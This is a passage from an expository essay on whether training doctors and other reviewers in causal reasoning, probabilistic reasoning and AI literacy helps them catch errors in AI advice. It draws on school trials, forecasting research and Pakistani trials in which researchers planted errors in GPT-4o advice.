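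A reviewer rarely has the data to make such adjustments. She can answer the six causal questions drawn from the pneumonia case by recognising a problem, without calculating its size. Low marks on the Leeds worksheet are therefore weaker evidence against training reviewers than they seem, though they are a good reason not to expect a short course to turn doctors or social workers into analysts.

The roles of analyst and reviewer overlap somewhat. An analyst choosing what to adjust for depends on someone who knows how caseworkers actually hand out places. A reviewer who hears that a model "adjusted for everything" should know that adjusting for the wrong thing can do harm, but she can learn this from one example like the sepsis nurse.

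### Lessons in judging treatment claims

Informed Health Choices, a project that teaches school students to judge claims about treatments, provides much better evidence that people can learn to ask the simpler questions. Its lessons cover ideas such as why a treatment needs a comparison and why the people being compared should be alike, which is the idea behind confounding.

*Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention* (Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues, 2020) reports the follow-up of a trial in 120 Ugandan primary schools. Half the schools, chosen at random, received a comic-style textbook and other materials for nine lessons. The children, mostly aged 10 to 12, took a test of 24 multiple-choice questions at the end of the term and again a year later.

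*Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year* (Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues, 2024) combined three similar trials in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda, with 244 secondary schools and 11,344 students. The course had ten 40-minute lessons. The table gives the share of students who passed the test in each set of trials.

| Trial and time of test | Schools given the lessons | Other schools |
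|---|---|---|
| Primary, end of term | 69.0% | 26.8% |
| Primary, one year later | 80.1% | 51.5% |
| Secondary, end of term | 58.1% | 25.7% |
| Secondary, one year later | 52.6% | 28.7% |

These are large effects for a course of nine or ten lessons, and most of the advantage lasted a year. In the primary-school trial, the advantage shrank because children in the other schools improved faster, which Nsangi and colleagues could not explain. The effect varied between countries. In Rwanda, 50.5% of students who had taken the lessons passed after a year, compared with 19.5% of those who had not, according to *What is the effect of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention*.

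Many students missed the later tests, especially in the primary trial, where 62% of the children in the schools with lessons and 45% in the other schools took the later test. The average score was an estimated 16.7 percentage points higher in the schools with lessons, and 6.4 points higher under a pessimistic assumption about who was missing.

Younger children struggled with the idea closest to confounding, which is whether the people being compared were alike. A year after the lessons, 29.3% of them correctly answered both questions on it, compared with 12.1% in the other schools. Secondary students did better. Chesire and colleagues found that 41.8% of those who had taken the lessons got both questions right, 21.1 percentage points more than in the other schools. This was the largest gain for any of the nine ideas taught.

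The teachers' results may be more relevant to training professionals. Teachers in the secondary trials attended a workshop of two or three days and then taught the lessons. A year later, 73.1% of them scored at least 14 out of 18, compared with 12.5% of teachers in the other schools. Most teachers in both groups had university degrees, so their general education had not taught them these ideas. A few days' training and a term of explaining the ideas to teenagers apparently did. However, the test covered exactly what the lessons had taught, and the results may not apply to clinicians judging patients in their own specialty.

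### From a test to a real decision

A reviewer has to apply ideas to cases her teacher never mentioned. The primary trial offers some evidence that children could do this. The test included two questions on an idea missing from the textbook, that an outcome may be associated with a treatment without being caused by it. A year later, 36.4% of the children who had taken the lessons got both right, compared with 27.3% of the others. The gain was real but modest, and the new idea was closely related to the ones they had studied.

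Chesire and colleagues also asked ten randomly chosen students from each school to describe a health claim they had heard in the past week. Among those who correctly identified the claim and the reason given for it, 61.6% of the students who had taken the lessons judged its reliability correctly, compared with 41.8% of those who had not.

This comparison has a selection problem. Random allocation made the two sets of schools similar, but the analysis included only students who had succeeded at the earlier steps, and more of the students who had lessons had done so. The remaining students in the two groups may therefore have differed in ability. The 20-point gap is encouraging but less reliable than the scores on the main test.

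The evidence on decisions is even weaker. When students explained whether they would act on the claim, 42.2% of those who had taken the lessons mentioned its reliability, compared with 34.1% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Among students who said whether personal experience influenced them, most in both groups said it did. In the primary trial, 53.7% of children who had taken the lessons said they had thought about the basis of the last claim they heard, compared with 48.8% of the others, and this difference was not statistically significant either.

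So a course can teach people to judge a claim when asked, without reliably changing what they do unprompted. That is a serious limitation for reviewers, who usually have to raise questions about a claim themselves.

The lessons may also have had an unwanted effect. About half of the secondary teachers who taught them said they had sometimes or often seen students rely on the false claims used as examples. Without the same information from other schools, it is unclear whether the lessons caused this. Even so, a course that shows reviewers faulty AI recommendations should make sure they remember the faults as well as the recommendations.

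### When causal information makes decisions worse

Experiments by Zheng, Marsh, Nickerson and Kleinberg suggest that it could backfire if a hospital displayed a causal diagram beside the AI's advice instead of training its staff. *Having too much information can lead us to make worse decisions* (Reynolds, 2020) describes how the researchers asked 1,718 people to advise Jane, a new university student who wanted to avoid gaining weight but still have fun with her friends. The choices were to take a half-hour walk every weekend, keep to a healthy diet, avoid her friends or watch less television.

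With no extra information, 88.8% chose the healthy diet, the answer the researchers considered correct. Only 82.7% chose it after reading a short account of how diet and exercise affect weight, and 80.1% after seeing the same kind of information as a diagram.

In a second experiment, participants were asked how a person with type 2 diabetes should manage the condition. Without a diagram, people with and without diabetes did about equally well. A diagram raised accuracy to 86.6% among those without the disease but lowered it to 50% among those who had it. In a third experiment, people used causal information well when it was about mind-reading aliens, a subject nobody had experience with.

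The researchers' explanation is that people combine a diagram with what they already believe, and the extra information can make them doubt an answer they would otherwise have got right. People who know nothing about the subject have only the diagram to use, and it helps them.

In *Causal information changes how we reason*, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) asked 337 people to explain their choices in four decisions about health and money. Accuracy was 61.6% without extra information, 53.5% with text and 50.1% with a diagram. Without extra information, people who drew on their own knowledge or experience tended to do better, but this advantage disappeared with a diagram. Those who read the text did worse when it partly matched their beliefs, perhaps because they had to reconcile the two.

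That account is plausible but tentative, because the researchers were exploring the data for patterns and did not check whether people's prior beliefs were true. Some of the "correct" answers are debatable. One question asked how a man with high blood pressure could best lower his risk of diabetes. People were marked wrong if, instead of blood pressure medication, they suggested that he walk rather than drive twice a month.

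Another explanation is that the diagrams contained too much information. Jane's diagram covered exercise as well as diet, which may have made a weekly walk look like a better answer than it was. Two of the researchers later tested this with 400 people and 12 everyday topics, such as saving money and buying a house. Accuracy was about 54% without a diagram and 75% with one that showed only the causes relevant to the best answer. Adding two more variables lowered accuracy to 63%.

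This suggests that causal information can help even on familiar subjects if it closely fits the decision. But the researchers knew the best answer when they drew the short diagrams, so each one pointed towards it. A hospital designing a display would not know in advance which causal path mattered for a particular patient. If it chose the wrong path, the diagram could distract the doctor from the right one.

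The participants in these experiments were untrained members of the public who received a finished diagram and a few lines of instruction. No one taught them to reason about causes, so the results are better evidence against adding diagrams to a screen than against teaching people to draw them. Drawing diagrams may also change which explanations people prefer. Kleinberg and colleagues mention an experiment on legal evidence in which people who drew causal models preferred simpler explanations than did people who only described the evidence. That preference could help a doctor ignore irrelevant details, but it could also lead her to overlook a second illness.

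The drop among people with diabetes should most concern anyone training experts, because experts also bring long experience to the decisions they review. A course could ask doctors to write down their own view of what causes what before they see a diagram or the AI's advice. They could then find the specific arrow where their view differs and ask what evidence supports it, instead of trying to blend two accounts that only partly match. This approach is worth testing, but nobody has yet shown that it prevents the drop.

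## Doctors and forecasters taught to reason with probabilities

A reviewer who suspects a flaw in a recommendation still has to judge how likely the AI is to be right about this patient. Doctors face a similar problem with every test result, and researchers have studied for decades how well doctors handle it.

In *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math*, Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues (2014) gave hospital staff a problem that researchers first put to doctors in 1978. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. How likely is it that someone with a positive result has the disease? Testing 1,000 people produces about 50 false positives and one true positive, so the chance is 1 in 51, or about 2% (Science News, *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*). Most of the staff got it wrong, and their most common answer was 95%.

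People who answer 95% seem to be ignoring the base rate. In a randomised trial, researchers described a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity to 1,361 physicians. They told one group nothing about how common the disease was and gave the other groups different figures. A positive result means a 50% chance of disease if 1% of people have it, and a 97% chance if 25% do. In every group, 67% to 82% of physicians chose an answer from 95% to 99.9%.

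### Where the estimates go wrong

In practice, clinicians have to estimate the base rate themselves. For *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), Morgan, Pineles and colleagues gave four short scenarios to 553 US primary care practitioners, about half of them doctors still in training. The practitioners estimated the chance of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The table shows their median estimates and, in brackets, the range that published evidence supports.

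| Disease and test | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart, exercise test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–2.5%) |
| Urinary infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.1%) |

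Every median was too high. The researchers could also work out the likelihood ratio each practitioner had used, knowingly or not, by dividing that practitioner's odds after the test by the odds before it.

For the urine culture, the median ratio was 9, which is what the evidence supports. But the practitioners started too high, giving a man with smelly urine and no pain a 20% chance of infection before the test. A ratio of 9 raises a 1% chance to about 8% and a 20% chance to 69%. For the exercise test, they used a ratio of 21 when the evidence supports 2 to 2.7. That would have raised even a correct starting estimate of 4.4% to 49% instead of 11%. After a negative mammogram, the typical practitioner didn't lower her estimate at all.

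These two errors need different remedies. A hospital can correct a wrong starting estimate by telling staff how common the condition is among patients like theirs, and Morgan and colleagues think this may be easier than teaching people to update their estimates correctly. They note that starting estimates for heart disease were closer to the evidence than those for the other conditions, perhaps because doctors already have calculators for it.

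Some of the overestimation may come from how doctors understood the question. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* suggests that physicians may have raised their stated probabilities because missing a disease can be worse than treating a healthy person. That could explain some of the answers about patients, but it explains less convincingly the answers to an abstract problem that Morgan and colleagues also set. That problem described no patient and supplied every number, and the median answer was again 95%. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports overestimates in six scenarios among 414 doctors in Istanbul, so overestimation isn't limited to doctors trained in America.

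### Restating the problem as counts

Natural frequencies are counts of people that preserve the base rate. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency* uses a mammogram problem to explain them. Suppose 1% of women have breast cancer, and a mammogram flags 90% of women with it and 9% of women without it. Bayes' rule gives the chance of cancer after a positive result:

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 9%

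The same problem in counts goes like this:

1. Of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer and 990 do not.
2. Of the 10 with cancer, 9 test positive.
3. Of the 990 without cancer, about 89 test positive.
4. That makes 98 positive results, of which 9 are true, or about 9%.

The last step needs only one division, because the counts already include the base rate. Using whole numbers doesn't guarantee this. For example, "90 of every 100 women with cancer and 9 of every 100 without it" leaves out the base rate by counting each group out of 100.

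Clinicians can also use counts to handle the overlapping evidence that misled the chest radiologists. In the earlier pneumonia example, 300 of every 1,000 patients with the same kind of shadow have the disease. The AI flags 270 of those 300 and 420 of the other 700, so 270 of the 690 flagged patients, or 39%, have pneumonia. The shadow enters the calculation only once. The hospital must first have counted how often the AI flags patients with such shadows.

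*Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* cites earlier research in which clinicians solved only 10% of such problems when the numbers were given as probabilities. In experiments with medical students, presenting the numbers as natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers by an average of 37 percentage points. The students received the problems already reworded, but AI systems usually show percentages, so reviewers would have to convert them to natural frequencies themselves.

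People can learn to reason with probabilities. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001), in *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours*, used a computer tutorial to teach some people to turn probabilities into counts and others to put them into Bayes' rule. Both groups could apply their method to new problems, but the group taught to use counts improved more at first and kept the skill longer.

In *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, Ruscio and his colleagues taught 113 students to use either Bayes' rule or one of three methods based on tables, grids or trees of counts. All the groups did equally well immediately afterwards, but four weeks later the Bayes' rule group solved fewer problems than the others. A hospital that tested its staff only at the end of the lesson could therefore miss the main benefit of teaching counts, which is that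 the skill lasts longer.

The skill also carries over to somewhat harder problems. In another experiment, people who had learned the method on problems with one test and two possible results solved 81% of problems with two tests, but only 40% of problems where a single test had three possible results. Many AI scores have far more than three possible values, so a short lesson may not be enough to teach people to interpret them unless the hospital groups the scores into bands.

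### An hour of training for forecasters

A reviewer often lacks the numbers to fill in a table of counts and has to estimate a probability from incomplete evidence. Researchers tested training for this kind of judgement on a large scale in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree gave probabilities for political and economic events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. They could change their forecasts until each question closed.

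In the first year, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned 1,593 forecasters to nine groups. Some had no training, some learned to imagine alternative scenarios, and some learned to reason about probability. Within each of these conditions, some forecasters worked alone, some worked alone but could see other people's forecasts, and some worked in teams. The probability module took about 45 minutes and taught people to:

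- begin with a reference class, meaning a set of similar past events, and ask how often the outcome occurred;
- average estimates from sources such as statistical models, polls and expert panels;
- project existing trends forward when a quantity changes continuously;
- watch for overconfidence, neglect of base rates and a preference for evidence that confirms what they already think.

The researchers judged accuracy by the Brier score, which is 0 at best and 2 at worst. For a yes/no event, let *p* be the stated probability, and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score adds the squared error for "yes" to the squared error for "no":

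Brier score = (*p* − *o*)² + [(1 − *p*) − (1 − *o*)]² = 2(*p* − *o*)²

Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 if it happens and 2 × 0.9² = 1.62 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5 either way.

Under this rule, doctors can expect their best score when they report the probabilities they actually believe. Suppose that 140 of 200 patients have an infection and a doctor can't tell which ones. If she gives each patient a 70% chance of infection, her average score is 0.42. If she exaggerates and gives each a 90% chance, it worsens to 0.50. A second doctor, who can partly distinguish infected patients from uninfected ones, gives 150 patients a 90% chance and 50 a 10% chance. If 135 of the first group and 5 of the second turn out to be infected, her average is much better, at 0.18.

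Both doctors' estimates are well calibrated, but only the second doctor separates likely cases from unlikely ones. Forecasting researchers call this ability resolution. A reviewer needs it to choose which recommendations to override.

### How much the forecasters gained

Training improved both calibration and resolution. The table shows average Brier scores for people who worked alone, on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

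| When they made the forecast | Year 1, untrained | Year 1, probability training | Year 2, untrained | Year 2, probability training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

Training improved forecasts modestly, but new information helped much more. Untrained forecasters in their last week did better than trained forecasters in their first. Teamwork also helped. In the last week of the first year's questions, untrained people in teams averaged 0.22, compared with 0.29 for trained people working alone. This gives hospitals a reason to try having reviewers discuss difficult cases as well as sending them on a course.

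*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang and colleagues, 2016) reports results from all four years of the training. Forecasters with probability training scored on average 10% better in the first year, then 12%, 6% and 7% better in the next three. Each year, they kept an advantage throughout a tournament of about nine months. That is impressive for a module that never took more than an hour, but the results don't show how long the effect of a single lesson lasts. In at least the first two years, forecasters could reopen the module at any time, and the researchers revised it between tournaments. The analysis also included only people who had attempted more than 30 questions, and they were probably keener than most hospital staff would be on a compulsory course.

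Starting with a reference class may have been the most useful part of the training. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used, and those who ticked the box for reference classes tended to be more accurate. Those who reported reviewing their past forecasts were less accurate, probably because people review their forecasts after a bad one. Similarly, using reference classes may not have caused the better accuracy, for example if people looked for them mainly on easier questions.

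### What repeated feedback contributes

Weather forecasters are the classic example of good calibration. Mellers and colleagues cite research from the 1980s in which meteorologists' stated chances of rain matched how often it rained. Studies also found good calibration among expert bridge players and racetrack bettors. All three groups repeatedly made similar predictions and got clear results, usually soon afterwards. The studies did not randomly withhold feedback, so they can't establish that feedback produced the calibration.

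The tournament also leaves open whether the same hour of training would help people who never find out how their predictions turned out, because both trained and untrained forecasters could see their Brier scores. It does show that training helps people who also receive feedback.

Feedback was not sufficient. Forecasters with a year's experience in the tournament were not significantly more accurate than newcomers, and participants remained somewhat overconfident even with regular scores. When they declared an outcome certain early in the period a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time.

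Forecasters can also draw the wrong lesson from a single result. One question asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian before the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often such deaths had occurred in similar periods, and lowered their estimates as the deadline approached. In December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer, which counted as such a death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. The teams' low estimates may still have been sensible, but only results from many questions could show whether they were.

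### Outcomes a reviewer never sees

None of these experiments involved AI advice. In the closest evidence from radiology, Martin found a fragile link between well-judged confidence and gains from using an AI. A reviewer who can restate an alert as counts will plausibly judge it better. Whether her own probability estimates become more accurate probably depends on what she later learns about her cases.

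Clinicians often learn the outcomes of only some of their decisions. Suppose an AI marks 1,000 scans as clear, but 20 of them show cancer. A radiologist overrides the AI on 50 scans and orders more tests, which find 5 cancers. She learns that 45 of her 50 overrides were unnecessary. She may never learn about the 15 cancers that she and the AI both missed, because they are diagnosed years later or at another hospital. Her feedback would encourage her to override less, although she missed three-quarters of the AI's errors.

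Treatment makes the results harder still to interpret. A forecast about Berlusconi had no effect on whether he resigned, but a doctor who overrides a low sepsis score and gives antibiotics may prevent the deterioration that would have shown she was right. Even immediate feedback can mislead in this situation. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiment saw the outcome for each of 60 fictitious patients immediately and still believed in a worthless AI label.

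Some parts of the training can work without personal feedback, as long as the hospital supplies the right figures.

| What the reviewer learns to do | What she needs in order to do it |
|---|---|
| Turn an alert into counts | The local base rate, and how often the AI flags patients with and without the condition |
| Start from a reference class | Outcomes for similar past patients |
| Give probabilities that match observed frequencies | Outcomes for many of her own estimates |
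| Recognise which advice to override | Outcomes for cases in which she followed the AI as well as those in which she overrode it |

### How a hospital could supply the feedback

A hospital would first have to record each reviewer's probability estimates before and after she sees the AI's advice. It could then calculate a Brier score for each set of estimates. If the score after the advice is lower on average, the advice is improving her estimates.

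The hospital also has to decide in advance what counts as the outcome, such as a biopsy result or a sepsis diagnosis within 48 hours. If there is no definitive test, a panel of specialists could judge the case without seeing the AI's advice or the reviewer's decision, though this would take a good deal of their time.

Staff would need to follow up the reviewer's overrides and a random sample of the cases in which she agreed with the AI. In the example of the 1,000 scans, a sample of 95 of the 950 cases in which she agreed would contain only one or two of the missed cancers on average. That is too few to score one radiologist, so the hospital would have to pool results across many radiologists or choose a more common condition.

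Reviewers should get their results in batches. Even a perfectly calibrated doctor who gives 50 patients an 80% chance of disease could easily find, by chance, that anywhere from 35 to 45 of them have it. The results should also separate cases in which the AI was right from those in which it was wrong, because a good overall score could come just from agreeing with an accurate system.

Old cases with known outcomes offer a quicker substitute. A reviewer could make 50 estimates in an afternoon and see her score the same day. *Does exposure to simulated patient cases improve accuracy of clinicians' predictive value* offers some evidence that learning from cases helps. In its experiment, 50 Toronto physicians were more accurate at estimating the chance of disease after a positive test when they had seen simulated patients than when they had read the test's statistics. Their estimates from the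 statistics were wrong by an average of 33 percentage points. A hospital using its own archive would have to include patients whom doctors sent home and later followed up, or the exercise would leave out the cases that doctors miss in everyday practice.

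## Three trials in Pakistan of doctors trained in AI literacy

An AI literacy course teaches how AI systems work, where they fail and how to check their output, whereas lessons in causal and probabilistic reasoning may not cover AI at all. A team at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), including the computer scientist Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and the economist Ayesha Ali, has run three randomised trials with doctors in Pakistan who had taken an AI literacy course.

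The course in the first two trials lasted 20 hours. Doctors learned what large language models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their answers. According to LUMS, they also learned to recognise when the AI is wrong. The listed topics do not include base rates or confounding.

### A large gain from using GPT-4o

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial that recruited 60 licensed doctors between December 2024 and May 2025, 58 of whom completed it. Some, chosen at random, could use the language model GPT-4o as well as their usual resources, such as Google, while the others had only their usual resources. Each doctor had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes.

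The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), describes the scoring. For each case, doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the diagnosis they thought most likely, and up to three next steps. Their choice of most likely diagnosis earned at most 2 points, the same as one well-chosen next step. The score therefore depended mainly on how fully and correctly doctors set out their reasoning.

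Doctors with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those without it. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2), and the two groups took about the same time per case. AcademicJobs' *Cheap AI Chatbots Transform Medical Diagnoses in Low-Resource Areas* reports that accuracy on the final diagnosis also rose by 34.3 points, so the gain did not come only from fuller write-ups.

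GPT-4o on its own scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who were using it (95% confidence interval 5.5 to 17.5), so those doctors would have scored higher, on average, by handing in the model's answers.

LUMS reports that doctors nevertheless outperformed the model in 31% of cases. Luck could explain this, because scores vary a lot from case to case. If the gap between a doctor's score and the model's followed a bell curve centred on 11.5 points in the model's favour, with a standard deviation of 24 points, doctors would win about 32% of the time without knowing anything the model had missed. Qazi gave a more informative detail, saying that the cases doctors won involved red flags and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have overlooked. If the same pattern appeared in a new set of cases, reviewers would know where to concentrate their checking.

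### Errors in three of the six cases

The second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place between June and August 2025. Its 44 doctors again had 75 minutes for six vignettes. This time they could choose whether to consult ready-made advice from GPT-4o on each case. Half the doctors got the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

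According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were meant to be subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to spot them. The table gives the preprint's results.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted fall (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
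| Accuracy of the most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The fall of 14.0 points is an average over all six cases, although only three contained an error. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the whole loss fell on half the cases:

(3 × loss on faulty cases + 3 × 0) / 6 = 14.0, so the loss on faulty cases = 28 points

Under the same assumption, the confidence interval is roughly 17 to 39 points. The assumption may not be quite right, because a doctor who spotted one error might have stopped trusting good advice. If that lowered her score by 4 points on each sound case, the loss on the faulty ones would be 24 points. If spotting an error made her more careful everywhere, and she gained 4 points on the sound cases, the loss on the faulty ones would be 32 points.

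The harm to doctors who read the faulty advice was probably greater than even 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The errors could not have misled doctors who never opened the advice, so if the 70% read it on every case, they lost an average of 28 / 0.7, or 40 points, on the faulty cases.

After twenty hours of training, these doctors were still vulnerable to mistakes that their medical knowledge should have let them catch. But their deference may have been reasonable, because they had good grounds to expect GPT-4o to be right most of the time. It had outscored the doctors using it in the first trial, and doctors who saw its unaltered advice in the second averaged 90.5% on the most likely diagnosis. The researchers had altered its advice so that it was wrong far more often than it probably would have been otherwise.

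The trial also had no group without AI advice. It shows that faulty advice is worse than sound advice, but not whether doctors given a mixture of the two did better or worse than they would have without any.

### A traffic light based on three models

The third trial tested a change to the screen. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 doctors six vignettes with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Every doctor received faulty advice on three of them. As in the first two trials, doctors needed at least 10 hours of training to take part.

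One group saw only the advice, and the other also saw two cues whenever they opened it. The top of the panel showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind doctors that it makes mistakes. The space below showed a numerical rating of the advice on that case, with a coloured light.

According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the advice, and the software averaged the ratings to set the color of the light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at least that high but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, an average of 85% would turn the light red and an average of 95% would turn it orange. A single rating below 100% was enough to prevent a green light, so the useful contrast was probably between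 red and orange.

Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). According to Syfrah (2026), a site that reproduces the trial's registration, the most accurate diagnosis now earned 18 points, while naming three plausible diagnoses earned 3 points in total. So this score mostly reflects whether doctors reached the right diagnosis, and it isn't comparable with the first trial's score.

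The gain is also an average over cases with sound advice and cases with faulty advice. Doctors might have gained 15.2 points on the faulty cases and nothing on the sound ones, which would mean they had become better at telling right advice from wrong. Or they might have gained 20 points on the faulty cases and lost 4.8 on the sound ones because orange lights led them to reject good advice. Both patterns average 7.6 points, but the second would do harm in a hospital where nearly all the advice was sound.

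The light may have looked more useful than it would be in practice, because the researchers had deliberately added the errors to ChatGPT's advice. GPT-5.1 and the other two models were therefore judging mistakes that none of them had made. A model's own mistakes are harder to detect this way, because another model trained on similar material may also rate them as correct. Using models from three different companies reduces that risk, but a hospital would need to test the light on naturally occurring errors before relying on it.

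It is also unclear how much the doctors contributed. The light marked which advice to doubt, and if it was usually right, the software had already done the hardest part of the review. The doctors still had to find the correct diagnosis when the advice looked doubtful, which is more realistic to expect in 12 minutes per case than finding every error without help.

### No untrained doctors to compare with

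Every participant in the three trials had taken a course, so none of the trials measured the effect of the course itself. The first trial measured the effect of access to GPT-4o among trained doctors, the second measured the effect of errors, and the third measured the effect of the cues.

The second trial had no untrained group, which would be needed to tell whether the course reduced the harm from faulty advice. If the advice would have lowered untrained doctors' scores on the affected cases by 40 points, the course prevented almost a third of the harm. If it would have lowered them by 28 points, the course made no difference. The drop might even have been only 20 points, which would mean the course increased the harm, for example by giving doctors too much confidence in their ability to spot mistakes. The results are equally compatible with all three possibilities.

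The nearest substitute is an American trial of GPT-4, whose participants had not taken such a course. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors six vignettes based on real patients and let a randomly chosen half use the model. The scoring closely resembled that of the first Pakistani trial.

| | First trial in Pakistan | Goh and colleagues |
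|---|---|---|
| AI literacy course | 20 hours | None |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-4 |
| Time allowed | 75 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Score without the model | 42.6% (mean) | 74% (median) |
| Score with the model | 71.4% (mean) | 76% (median) |
| Model alone | About 83% (mean) | 92% (median) |

The American doctors gained 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 4 to a gain of 8. Sánchez points out that this range rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

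In Pakistan, the model alone scored about 40 points more than unaided doctors, and doctors who used it closed about 29 points of that gap, or 71%. In the American trial, the gap was 18 points, and doctors who used the model closed 2 points of it, or 11%. The trained doctors seem to have benefited far more from the model, which is easy to read as evidence for training.

But the trials differed in much more than training, and any of those differences could be a confounder. The most important is probably the starting score. A doctor who scores 43% alone has more to gain from help than one who scores 74%, and may be more willing to accept it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* illustrates this with 28 doctors in four groups, from those who had just finished residency to consultant haematologists. The groups' scores differed significantly when the doctors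 worked alone, but the differences disappeared after they had seen a model's output.

It is also unclear whether doctors who are familiar with language models gain more. In the American trial, doctors who already used the models more than once a month gained 5 points and the others lost half a point, but the confidence intervals were wide and overlapped heavily. AcademicJobs reports that in Pakistan, the doctors who had used them least gained the most.

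Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors in their trial may have written poor prompts. The researchers had refined their own prompt through repeated attempts before running the model alone, which the doctors had no chance to do. The Pakistani course taught prompting among other skills, so this explanation, if correct, would support training. Sánchez lists two other possible explanations, that doctors clung to their first ideas or that they dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, and notes that the trial tested none of the three.

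The format of a model's advice also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, doctors who saw a model's standard answer were 5.0 points more accurate than those without advice, and doctors who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the format of the advice had a large effect across the whole experiment. The second and third trials in Pakistan also gave doctors ready-made advice, so skill at prompting could not have helped them.

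### Wrong information from any source

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong information damages a doctor's reasoning whatever its source, so the harm from planted errors is not specific to AI. A misleading referral letter, an incorrect laboratory result or a mistaken specialist could have had the same effect.

The objection is a good one, because automation bias means giving a machine's advice more credit than it deserves, not just being misled by it. To show this bias, researchers would need to give some doctors the same wrong advice under a colleague's name, which the second trial did not do. The distinction hardly matters for a patient, though, because a hospital that introduces a language model adds a new source of wrong information, and doctors may consult it far more often than they would ask a colleague.

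Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the right response to AI advice depends on whether the AI or the doctor is more accurate and whether they make different mistakes. These two factors define four zones, and a sensible policy for each is fairly easy to work out.

| | Mostly the same mistakes | Mostly different mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| **AI more accurate** | Follow the AI, because a reviewer will catch little | Follow the AI by default, and override it in the kinds of case where it is known to fail |
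| **Reviewer more accurate** | Rely on the reviewer, because the AI will add little | Let the reviewer decide first, then use the AI to look for what she missed |

An invented example shows why the second question matters. An AI answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly, and a doctor answers 70 correctly. If the AI's 20 mistakes are all among the doctor's 30, she can't correct any of them from her own knowledge, and together they can get at most 80 right.

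If their mistakes are independent, the doctor and the AI will both be wrong on only 6 questions, so a doctor who could always tell which of them was right would score 94. They disagree on 38 questions, with the AI right on 24 and the doctor on 14. She scores 80 if she always accepts the AI's answer and 70 if she always keeps her own. She beats the AI only if, on those 38 questions, she is more than 1.7 times (24/14) as likely to keep her answer when she is right as when she is wrong.

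The zones are easy to define, but it is hard for a hospital to find out which one it is in. It could compare doctors' unaided answers with the AI's on old cases, but a new case may still fall outside the usual zone without warning. In the second trial, GPT-4o's advice was normally at least as good as a doctor's own view, but on the three altered cases doctors should have trusted their own judgment. The traffic light in the third trial was in effect an attempt to alert doctors to such cases.

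### The argument for letting the model decide

In both the first Pakistani trial and the American one, the model alone scored higher than doctors who could consult it. Some people conclude that a doctor's review adds little in such cases, or even makes results worse. This follows from the formula for accuracy after review whenever doctors override more right answers than wrong ones.

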